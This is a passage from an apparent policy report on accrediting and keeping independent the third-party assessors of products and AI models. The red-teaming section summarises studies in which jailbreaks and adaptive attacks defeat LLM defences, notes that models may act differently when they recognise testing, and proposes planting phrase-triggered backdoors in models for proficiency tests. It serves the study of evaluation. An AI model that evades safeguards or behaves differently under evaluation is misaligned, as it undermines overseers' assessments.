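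Governments began by checking their own notified bodies. By the end of 2012, nearly all the countries with bodies that assessed high-risk devices had re-examined and confirmed the designations, although at least eight countries required corrections or narrowed a body's scope. From early 2013, joint teams of the national authority, experts from other countries and Commission inspectors repeated the checks.

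By May 2014 the teams had inspected notified bodies in 22 of the 23 countries that had any. They found between 5 and 20 failures to meet the requirements in every inspection, and major failures in about half the countries. The most common problems were weak evidence of staff qualifications, shallow review of manufacturers' clinical evidence, and poor sampling of technical files. These are failures of competence in the bodies' central work, yet many of the governments had only recently confirmed that their notified bodies were fit to do it. In at least one country, the inspectors also found the supervising authority so weak that it needed rapid improvement.

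After the first twelve inspections, *Notified bodies dropping like flies?* (Maxwell, 2013) identified five notified bodies that had lost their designation for a class of devices or had it suspended. One was the only notified body in Lithuania. Lighter sanctions, such as a ban on taking new customers, did not appear in the public database. When a member state withdrew a designation, the certificates the body had issued for the affected products also became invalid. Much of the penalty therefore fell on manufacturers, some of which may have done nothing wrong.

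In September 2013 the Commission made joint assessment compulsory before any member state could designate or renew a notified body for most medical devices. One of the first five compulsory assessments ended in a refusal. The industry association MedTech Europe's factsheet *Notified Bodies (NBs)* (2018) reports 87 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012 and 59 in 2018. Clinica's *More Notified Bodies Bite The Dust* gives a similar fall, from around 80 to 58.

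These counts don't measure quality. Some bodies left voluntarily, several before anyone had announced an inspection, and those that remained later had too little capacity. The inspection findings are stronger evidence that the reform was needed, because outside inspectors found serious faults that national supervisors had tolerated. California's SB 813 has one state agency approve AI auditors, with no outside team to check its judgement.

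### Fabricated test data

Fraud is harder to catch than incompetence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, warned in February 2024 that more and more outside laboratories were producing unreliable test data for device makers. According to the FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data*, some laboratories had invented results and others had copied them from submissions for other devices.

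The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* names three Chinese laboratories that the agency found had copied results or created false or otherwise invalid data. The FDA rejects every study from them until they resolve the problem. MedTech Dive reported that the agency had noticed "highly improbable" results from guinea pig tests at one of the laboratories.

The FDA does not state whether these three laboratories were accredited, but its own accreditation scheme, ASCA, provides more direct evidence. Laboratories in the scheme must meet ISO/IEC 17025 and additional FDA requirements, and in return the FDA accepts a summary of their test results. The FDA's *Withdrawn ASCA Testing Laboratories* lists four laboratories removed between January 2024 and January 2026. The FDA's *ASCA-Accredited Testing Laboratories* (2025) explains that in some cases the reasons included doubts about data integrity,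 but the agency does not identify which laboratories.

A witnessed assessment shows what a laboratory can do while someone is watching, but it gives little protection against a competent laboratory that copies old results to save time. The FDA was well placed to notice copying because it receives files from many laboratories and can compare them. Few AI assessors' full reports reach a single reader who could do the same. The EU's AI Office may eventually collect enough to compare, because developers must send it reports on their riskiest models.

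### Can red-teaming meet the laboratory standard?

Some AI evaluations could meet much of ISO/IEC 17025 fairly soon. For example, a testing firm that counts how many known security flaws a model can exploit can check that every flaw is exploitable, compare automatic scoring with experts' judgement, and repeat the test to see how much the score varies. The firm would still have to show that the score predicts what the model can do against real targets, but a laboratory that follows a published method also relies on others for that kind of evidence.

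Open-ended red-teaming is a much poorer fit for accreditation. A red team can write down its tools, hours and topics, but two teams following the same description may try different attacks. Publishing every attack in advance would make the work easier to repeat, but developers could then train their models against that list, and the results would be weak evidence of how the models handle other attacks.

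Kuch and Kirmes suggest that AI testing may need synthetic reference datasets, which would give laboratories a common object to measure. These datasets could help laboratories measure bias, or accuracy on a defined task. It is much less clear what the reference value would be for a model's resistance to an inventive attacker.

Notified bodies have faced a milder form of this problem with ordinary software. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), medical device assessors used to insist on examining the manufacturer's whole quality system when a device contained software, because nobody can test software exhaustively. The newer rules allow manufacturers to choose other routes, but according to the report, no maker of software devices is known to have done so. Assessors in an established field therefore came to rely heavily on the development process,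 with tests as only part of the evidence.

A laboratory standard aims to make a test's result depend as little as possible on who performs it. In red-teaming, the result depends heavily on the tester. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that people hired to attack protected models over several turns of conversation succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests in a standard set. The same defences had reported failure rates in single digits under automated, single-message attacks.

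*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap. Its attacks, adapted to each of twelve published defences, broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Neither study is a proficiency test, because the attackers used different methods and had different amounts of time. But they show that two competent-looking reports on the same defence could give attack success rates that differ by a factor of ten or more, a disagreement that would fail at least one laboratory in a proficiency test for sulphur dioxide.

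Keeping records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work is the easiest requirement for a red team to meet. The team can log every prompt and answer, the model version, the settings, the hours worked and the failed attempts. An independent expert could then check whether the evidence supports the report. Repeating the work is harder, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time and the developer may replace the version that the team tested.

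The tester's identity can also affect the result. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. A red team would therefore need to record how it presented itself. A similar but larger problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested.

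An organiser could run a proficiency test by giving several teams the same frozen model and the same number of hours. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the model has, so the organiser could plant some, for instance by training the model to drop its safeguards when a certain phrase appears, and count how many each team finds. This would expose teams that find almost nothing. A good score would be weaker evidence, since planted weaknesses may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, or different in kind.

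For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, evaluations, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that the work needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each it needs, how to apply them, and who should accredit the profession. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should match the development team role for role. An accreditation body would need similarly skilled people to judge such a team, and AI companies compete to hire the same people.

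A laboratory can report a test result without judging whether it is good enough, but a certifier working to ISO/IEC 17065 needs requirements that the product either meets or fails. There is no agreed limit on how often a model may help with a dangerous request, and no agreed minimum for how many hours of expert attack its safeguards must withstand. If the developer sets these thresholds itself, the assessor's accreditation would not show that they were strict enough.

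### What 300 failed attacks prove

Red teams can at least state their uncertainty better than by reporting only "no harmful output found". Suppose a team tries 300 times to get instructions for a nerve agent from a chatbot and fails every time. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would occur only 5% of the time:

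(1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

The team can therefore report with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1% per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

This is a weak guarantee against a persistent attacker. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts would pass the team's test about 74% of the time, but an attacker who made a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

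Even the 1% bound assumes that the 300 attempts are independent and that the grader catches every harmful answer. If the attempts are rewordings of ten basic ideas, and each idea either works or fails in all its versions, the team has effectively made ten attempts and the bound rises to 26%. If the grader, often another AI model, misses half of the harmful answers, the bound on the true rate doubles from 1% to about 2%.

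Most importantly, the bound holds only if real attacks resemble the ones tested. A notified body that samples boilers has good reason to expect the next ones to be similar, because the same production line makes them. Attackers choose their methods, share the ones that work and may have months to find something the red team never tried. The 300 failed attempts give no numerical bound for such an attack. A careful testing firm would therefore limit its claim to the kinds of attack its team tried, and report how skilled the testers were and how long they had.

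### The certificates and standards that exist now

CEN-CENELEC's report sorts assessment standards into levels, from those for accreditation bodies down to those for the product or company being assessed. AI management systems now have standards at every level. A developer follows ISO/IEC 42001, a certifier follows ISO/IEC 42006 when it audits the developer, and an accreditation body can check the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific rules, including rules on auditors' competence, to the general standard for certifiers of management systems. None of these standards requires the certifier to red-team the developer's models.

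The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It combines a review of a company's controls with repeated technical tests of its agent, such as tests for data leaks and resistance to attack. This gives buyers more evidence about the system itself than a management certificate does. But the start-up owns the standard and also approves its auditors, so the national accreditation chain gives no independent assurance of their skill.

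| Document | What it covers | Who checks the assessor? | Are tests of the AI system compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system of an organisation that develops or uses AI | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | Not by the certifier |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 | An accreditation body | No |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents and the controls around them | The standard's owner | Yes |
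| CEN-CENELEC's report | Methods for assessing AI under the EU's rules | Not applicable; it offers no certificate | No |

CEN-CENELEC's report reviews methods and sets no requirements that a company could claim to meet. It prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for outside assessment of high-risk AI systems. It also compares the AI Act's procedure with the established modules and finds that a review of documents and quality assurance alone matches module H1. Under that module, the notified body examines the design and the quality system but does not approve a specimen against which later products can be checked. If the assessor also examines the data and runs its own tests, the procedure is closer to the type examination of a boiler.

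### Should accreditation start before the science is ready?

The best argument for starting accreditation early is that much of good assessment does not depend on settled science. An accreditation body can already check whether an AI assessor keeps complete records, protects confidential material, reports failed attempts and has a second person review its conclusions. A published scope of accreditation would also stop a firm that is competent in one kind of test from claiming competence in all of them. An accreditation body can also suspend a careless firm, which no one can do under the White House Accord or the Illinois law.

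Delaying accreditation also has risks. European governments spent years removing weak notified bodies whose certificates manufacturers already relied on. Once laws require AI audits, developers will buy them from whoever is available. Early accreditation could also create demand for the proficiency tests that the field lacks, since laboratories that must take part in comparisons will pay someone to organise them.

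Critics reply that accreditation would certify a firm's procedures and that buyers would mistake this for proof of skill. Groves and colleagues found support for accreditation among their interviewees but conclude that it is "not a silver bullet". Some practitioners felt that standards often narrow an assessment and weaken its results. A large accounting firm could easily satisfy rules on records and review even if its red team found very little, while a small group of gifted attackers might fail the same rules or never apply. If the law reserved the work for accredited firms, assessments could get worse.

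Experience with notified bodies supports this criticism, since inspectors found gaps in officially designated bodies' staff qualifications and core reviews. Authorities improved matters by sending outside experts to examine the bodies' actual work. An accreditation body could partly answer the criticism in the same way, by rescoring a sample of an AI testing firm's tests or giving the firm a model with planted weaknesses to test.

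On balance, the evidence supports accrediting AI testing firms early, but only for a narrow range of work. Accreditation could cover named evaluations with fixed tasks, record-keeping and reporting. It should not cover open-ended red-teaming until proficiency tests can distinguish strong teams from weak ones, and laws should not yet restrict red-teaming to accredited firms.

Even a narrow scope would need frequent revision. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government blog series, uses the example of cybersecurity to warn that a more detailed certification may go out of date sooner when the product keeps changing. The Macau laboratory's certificate can sensibly run for more than three years because sulphur dioxide doesn't change, but an accredited test of a model's hacking skill might be too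 easy for the next model within months.

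## Can an assessor stay impartial when the company it assesses pays?

A skilled assessor can still soften its findings to keep a client. EU product law allows manufacturers to pay their assessors, but tries to block the most obvious ways that payment could influence the result. The best field evidence suggests that a serious problem remains. In an experiment in India, auditors reported far more honestly after the plants they inspected stopped choosing and paying them, and other engineers began repeating their measurements. AI assessors face similar pressure, but have fewer potential clients and are subject to weaker rules.

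### What the EU rules forbid, and why

An assessor who helped to design a product has a reason to overlook its faults. Decision No 768/2008/EC, which contains the model rules that the gas regulation and many other product laws copy, therefore bars a notified body, its senior managers and its assessors from designing, making, supplying, installing, owning or maintaining the products they assess. The body may still heat its own offices with a boiler it has certified. The ban extends to consultancy. An engineer who advised a manufacturer on a new burner and later tested it would be judging their own advice, and the notified body could lose its consultancy income if it failed the burner.

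Because of the ban on tying salaries to results, an individual assessor earns the same whether the boiler passes or fails. The firm still has a financial reason to pass it, because it needs the manufacturer's repeat business.

The rules allow some ownership ties between assessors and industry. A notified body must be independent of the organisation and the product it assesses, but a body that belongs to the manufacturers' own trade association can qualify if it demonstrates its independence. ISO/IEC 17065 also allows a certifier to have a sister company that sells consultancy or makes the certified product, provided that the certifier's managers, and the staff who review files and decide on certificates, stay out of the sister company's work.

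The standard's separation of testers from decision-makers guards against a less obvious pressure. An engineer who has spent weeks with a client's staff may come to like them, or may not want to admit that an early test missed something. A colleague who only reads the file has less at stake, though both work for the firm that receives the fee. The certifier must also take advice on its impartiality from a balanced set of affected groups, usually through a committee. If management ignores that advice, the committee can go to the authorities or the accreditation body.

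A client that disagrees with a decision can appeal, and the people who decide the appeal must not have worked on the certificate. This protects manufacturers from arbitrary refusals. It also gives an angry client a formal way to complain, so it has less reason to threaten to switch to another certifier.

Staff who move between companies can bring loyalties with them. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which legislators wrote after the breast implant scandal, has the most specific rules on this. For three years after joining a notified body, a person may not assess a manufacturer they used to work for or advised on devices. A lead auditor should not normally lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. The notified body must also publish its senior managers' declarations of interest.

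Article 31 of the AI Act applies many of these ideas to the notified bodies that will assess high-risk AI systems. They must be independent of the system's provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. They may not take part in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems, or in conflicting activities, which again include consultancy. The article is less specific than the Medical Device Regulation because it sets no fixed waiting period for former employees and does not expressly ban linking assessors' pay to results.

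None of these rules limits how much of a notified body's income may come from one client. A body could obey all of them and still know that refusing to certify one client's product would cost it a large share of next year's revenue.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested the effect of this pressure in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Under the usual arrangement, a plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors needed the regulator's certification and could lose it for false reporting.

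The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. The researchers left 240 plants under the usual arrangement and randomly assigned the other 233 to a package of changes:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set above the usual market price;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements, and the auditors knew that this would happen;
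- in the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely the reported readings matched the repeat measurements.

Repeating part of an assessor's work in this way is called a back-check. The researchers also back-checked plants under the usual arrangement, which let them estimate how accurate those auditors' reports were. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants broke the limit on particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit, where an auditor inventing a number might well put it. Across all the pollutants in the comparison, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

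The package cut the rate of false compliance by about 80%, which would leave it at roughly 6%. In a survey after the audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution partly because they went to a regulator with the power to punish plants.

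The study gives strong evidence that the package worked, because plants were chosen at random to receive it, but much weaker evidence for any single part. The treated plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks at the same time. Auditors may have become honest because the plant could no longer dismiss them, because they expected to be caught, or because the higher fee now covered the cost of measuring properly. Accuracy-linked pay was introduced later, but for the whole treated group at once, so a change between the two years could also reflect growing experience with the system.

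Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed one. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This counts against any scheme that relies mainly on screening assessors for good character, including the parts of accreditation that check a firm's policies on integrity.

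The exact figures from Gujarat won't transfer to AI. The auditors there measured physical quantities by established methods, and another engineer could return to the same chimney soon afterwards to check the reading. When a red team reports that it failed to break a model, there is no equally clear correct answer to check the report against. That probably makes it easier for AI assessors to soften their findings, because a weak report is harder to distinguish from an honest difference of judgement.

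### What changes the findings of factory auditors

The Gujarat package leaves open whether it matters on its own who pays the assessor. Evidence from global supply chains helps answer that question. Clothing brands and other large buyers often require their suppliers' factories to be audited for problems such as child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. The buyer pays for some of these audits, and the factory pays for others.

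*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when everyone on the team was a man.

These findings are associations from ordinary business records, and nobody repeated the inspections to check what the auditors had missed. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in ways the statistics don't capture. The finding about returning auditors could also have an innocent explanation, if some factories had fixed the problems found the first time. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, and here it appeared within a single company with one brand name to protect.

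The other findings show that money is only one influence on auditors. Auditors may also miss problems through inexperience or because they have grown used to a factory. The Medical Device Regulation's three-year limit on lead auditors addresses the problem of familiarity. In AI, rotation can lose useful knowledge, since a team that tested a developer's previous model knows its tools and earlier weaknesses. Bringing in one new tester who hasn't read the old reports might preserve most of that knowledge and make the team less inclined to assume that areas found safe last year are still safe.

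### Where the interests of AI assessors lie

A boiler certifier may serve hundreds of manufacturers, but an assessor that specialises in the most capable AI models has only a handful of possible clients, and they talk to one another. Under the global ethics code for accountants, a listed audit client counts as a threat to a firm's independence once it supplies more than 15% of the firm's fees for two years in a row, and the firm must then apply extra safeguards. Even if an AI assessor earned all its income equally from the six signatories of the White House Accord, each would supply about 17%, which is above the accountants' threshold.

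Firms that also sell safeguards, such as Gray Swan and HiddenLayer, have a conflict of interest that can make their reports too harsh or too lenient. When such a firm tests a prospective customer's unprotected model, each weakness it finds is a reason for the customer to buy its product. When it tests a model that its own product protects, it gains by finding few weaknesses. The firm's knowledge of real attacks may also make it a better tester, so a complete ban on firms that both test models and sell safeguards could exclude some of the better testers.

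Share ownership creates a simpler conflict of interest. A researcher who leaves an AI developer may keep stock in it, and a damaging report could lower that stock's value. Donor-funded assessors may face the same conflict if a large donor has invested in a developer. An assessor can truthfully declare that it takes no money from AI companies even if its donors' wealth depends on them.

Confidentiality terms can also hide the conflict of interest itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the FrontierMath benchmark of difficult mathematics problems with funding from OpenAI, which received access to most of the problems and solutions. The public learned of the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that this had been a mistake. OpenAI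 may well have earned the score fairly, but mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark couldn't take OpenAI's involvement into account when they agreed to contribute.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes such contracts as individually negotiated and rarely public. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published. The paper proposes standard contract terms, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of its contributors come from organisations that would carry out audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so some of them stand to gain from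 more auditing, though not obviously from stricter rules for auditors.

The paper also tries to protect the client from unfairness. It holds that a developer should have a structured chance to correct factual errors before publication, but no undue influence over the conclusions. In practice, correcting facts and influencing conclusions may be hard to separate. A developer can correct a factual statement such as "The model had internet access during this test", but it can also use a long series of supposed factual corrections to challenge a conclusion such as "The model's safeguards are inadequate". An assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to accept more of these corrections than it should.

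### The dispute over METR's ties

METR takes no fees from developers, so its case helps show which conflicts of interest remain without payment. In September 2026 it became the subject of a public dispute as companies and officials argued about who should evaluate the most capable models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers.

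Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. They also pointed to ties to the companies themselves. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

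METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to judging what models can do.

The timing matters because the accountants' ethics code bars a person from working on an audit while an immediate family member is a director of the client, or if that relative was a director during the period the audit covers. On the dates METR gives, the investigation would meet that standard, but a new investigation of OpenAI by the same person would not. The code doesn't bind METR, though, and the dates settle only whether the relative was formally a director at the time. Companies usually approach a future board member before announcing the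 appointment, so a stricter rule would also depend on when those talks began.

The statement about funding addresses financial dependence, but the critics had mostly raised personal ties. The small community explains why these ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless. Still, if everyone with a former employer, close friend or spouse at a leading AI company had to stand aside, there might be too few competent people left to carry out an assessment. The Medical Device Regulation deals with the same difficulty by barring people from assessing a former employer for a fixed time, while leaving them free to assess other companies.

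The complaint about effective altruism is of a different kind. A shared belief that AI is dangerous would, if anything, push an assessor towards harsher findings, whereas friendship with a developer's staff might push it towards milder ones. Either could distort a report, but readers need to know which applies. European rules on notified bodies cover commercial interests in detail but barely address convictions, and it's hard to see how a regulator could screen for convictions without politicising the choice of assessors.

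Some proposed alternatives have worse conflicts of interest. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies could review each other's models. A competitor may have excellent testers, but it gains directly from a rival's bad result and from anything it learns during the review. Article 31 would not allow this arrangement for a notified body, which must be independent of the provider's competitors.

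### What METR's reviews of Anthropic show

Two months later METR published two reviews of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. They tested METR's willingness to contradict a company it relied on for access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took eleven weeks at the company and the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. The team conducted about fifteen staff interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

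*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

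In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR separately estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

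METR's disagreement is evidence of its independence, because an assessor that cared only about future access could have ignored the difference between 1.97 and "less than two". But METR still endorsed the conclusion that mattered most to the company, that the risk was low. This single case can't show how METR would behave if it had to report that a model was too dangerous to release.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the contract let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information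 that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some of the removed material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

These terms are better for the public than the ones METR accepted in 2025, when OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5. Readers now know the assessor's verdict and know that evidence is missing. They still can't check the reasoning, which matters because an honest expert could have reached a noticeably different conclusion from the same files. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny reports that even in METR's visible calculations, the estimate from benchmark scores varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the choice of analysis.

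Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to its rivals, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason. A second group of experts could read the complete file and report whether they agree, which wouldn't require full publication. Without that, the public has to trust METR's judgement, even though METR needs the goodwill of the company that decides whether it sees the next model. Outsiders can also learn only so much from cases like this, because a developer that expects a hostile report can refuse access.

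### Conflict rules in California, Illinois and the Accord

California's AB 1405 has the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules of the new American measures. The enacted text, as published by CalMatters, bars an auditor from taking an assignment if it has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such a relationship. "Other relationship" seems broad enough to cover a marriage, but the wording leaves much to the judgement of the auditor, who will usually be the first to apply it.

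The auditor also may not evaluate its own work, which includes any system or control it materially designed, built or operated for the client. A security firm therefore could not audit a company's controls if the audit covered its own filter. It could apparently audit first and sell the filter afterwards, but it could not then audit that filter the next year. This rule is narrower than the one in ISO/IEC 17065, which bars certifiers from offering consultancy to their clients.

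AB 1405 restricts people who move from the company to the auditor more than those who move the other way. A person who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit may not help audit it for the next 12 months, a third of the waiting period for medical devices. Individual auditors may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit, but they may do so as soon as it ends. An earlier draft, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), would have barred them from accepting employment with the client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this. Auditors who hope to work for a client may go easy on it, so the change removed a useful protection, although it also makes auditing a less restrictive career for the few people who can do it.

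Some rules in AB 1405 make misconduct easier to discover. Audit firms may not punish employees who report violations to the attorney general or the state's labour commissioner. Firms must also keep the documents supporting each result for at least ten years, so investigators can examine them if a model later causes harm.

Illinois has shorter and firmer rules. Latham & Watkins explain that SB 315 bars the assessor and the company it assesses from holding financial interests in each other. Unlike California's test, the ban applies whether or not the interest would affect anyone's judgement. It would clearly cover shareholdings. It is less clear whether it would cover a separate contract to supply security software, and friendships and marriages fall outside the ordinary meaning of "financial interest".

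During the debate, the Illinois Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Legislators then clarified who could do the work, and the final Act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and access to experts on frontier-model safety. Its rules on financial interests would not disqualify a neighbour who owned no shares in the developer.

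Illinois also gives outsiders limited ways to check whether an auditor was too lenient with its client. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep that report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a court might eventually obtain it. Until then, the developer's redactions limit what officials and the public can read.

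The White House Accord uses the word "independent" without defining it. Avani Desai calls this a critical gap in *Schellman CEO* (2026), because two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them, which nothing in the Accord forbids. Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system and sells the kind of accredited assurance that stricter rules would favour, but readers can easily check the criticism against the Accord's two-page text.

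| Pressure on the assessor | EU notified bodies | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial stake in the client | Must be independent of the client | Ban if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Ban, in both directions | No rule |
| Other work for the client | Ban on consultancy that conflicts with independence | Ban on auditing its own work | No separate ban | No rule |
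| Pay that depends on the result | Ban for managers and assessors in most product laws; not express in the AI Act | No express ban, but a general duty of objectivity | Ban | No rule |
| Staff who arrive from the client | Three-year wait for medical devices | 12-month wait for people with material responsibility | Report must disclose conflicts | No rule |
| Staff who leave for the client | No fixed wait | Ban only during the audit | Report must disclose conflicts | No rule |
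| Large share of income from one client | No limit | No limit | No limit | No rule |

### Does reputation keep assessors honest?

Defenders of client-paid assessment reply that an assessor's reputation is its main asset. A developer pays for an outside report because customers, investors and officials will believe it. If people learn that the assessor softens its findings, both the report and the assessor's business lose value. On this view, wanting future business pushes an assessor towards honesty, and detailed conflict-of-interest rules mostly add cost.

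Whether that works depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose that an honest but critical report would lose an assessor a repeat contract worth $1 million, and that exposure for softening the report would lose it $20 million of future business. The assessor gains from softening whenever

probability of exposure × $20 million < $1 million

which means whenever the probability is below 5%. A valuable reputation raises the cost of being caught, but it can't do much if almost nobody is.

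In the Gujarat experiment, auditors had certificates to lose, but false reports were still common because few people repeated the measurements. Auditors who worked under both the original and reformed systems had the same reputation at every plant but reported more honestly under the reformed one, so reputation alone was evidently not enough. The supply-chain study is less conclusive, but its auditors all worked for one established company and still reported fewer problems when the factory paid.

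The argument also assumes that the people who rely on a report choose who writes it. Someone buying a second-hand car wants an honest opinion from the mechanic they hire, but an AI developer may want the least demanding assessment that outsiders will still accept. If officials and customers can't tell how rigorous an assessor is, a lenient one will have as good a reputation as any other and be easier to satisfy.

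For some AI work, though, outsiders can quickly expose an assessor's mistakes. When an assessor vouches for the safeguards on a public chatbot, thousands of people can try to break them the same day, and researchers gain prestige by succeeding. A red team that missed an easy attack would soon look careless. Concern for reputation is probably a stronger check on this kind of testing than it was on pollution auditors in Gujarat, at least for attacks simple enough for outsiders to find.

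It is much weaker for internal audits and tests of dangerous capabilities, the areas where the Accord and the Illinois Act put most emphasis on auditing. Outsiders can't repeat an interview with a developer's safety team, and usually can't obtain a version of the model with its refusals removed. A catastrophe that would reveal a bad assessment may never happen, or may happen years later with a different model.

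METR's reviews of Anthropic fit reasonably well with the argument that reputation keeps assessors impartial, since METR is a donor-funded research group with little to offer except credibility, and it gave up some goodwill to disagree publicly. But METR doesn't need Anthropic's fees. A commercial auditor that Anthropic hires under the Accord will face the same choice about whether to disagree publicly, but could lose its contract renewal if it does, and the public may never see what it chooses to leave out.

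## Can a company choose the assessor or test most likely to pass it?

A company that expects a harsh report from one assessor can look for a more lenient assessor. It can also keep the same assessor and change what the assessor examines. EU product law blocks some of these moves, mainly by barring a manufacturer from applying to more than one notified body at a time. Developers of general-purpose AI models face almost no such rules.

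Test-shopping means choosing the assessor, test, sample or version most likely to give a favourable result, and reporting only that result. It takes four forms, which a company can combine:

- hiring the most lenient assessor;
- picking a test or a scope that avoids the product's weak points;
- submitting a special sample or version, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software recognised the laboratory test;
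- commissioning several assessments and publishing only the good result.

The last of these can mislead the public even if every assessor is honest and the company believes its product is safe.

### How luck can pass an unsafe product

Suppose an honest assessor wrongly passes an unsafe product with probability 0.2, and different assessors make their mistakes independently. A company that hires n assessors and needs only one pass gets the unsafe product passed with probability 1 − 0.8<sup>n</sup>. That probability is 0.49 with three assessors and 0.67 with five.

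Assessors who follow the same standard will tend to miss the same faults, so their mistakes are not fully independent. If all five assessors always made the same mistakes, hiring the other four would leave the company's chance of passing at 0.2.

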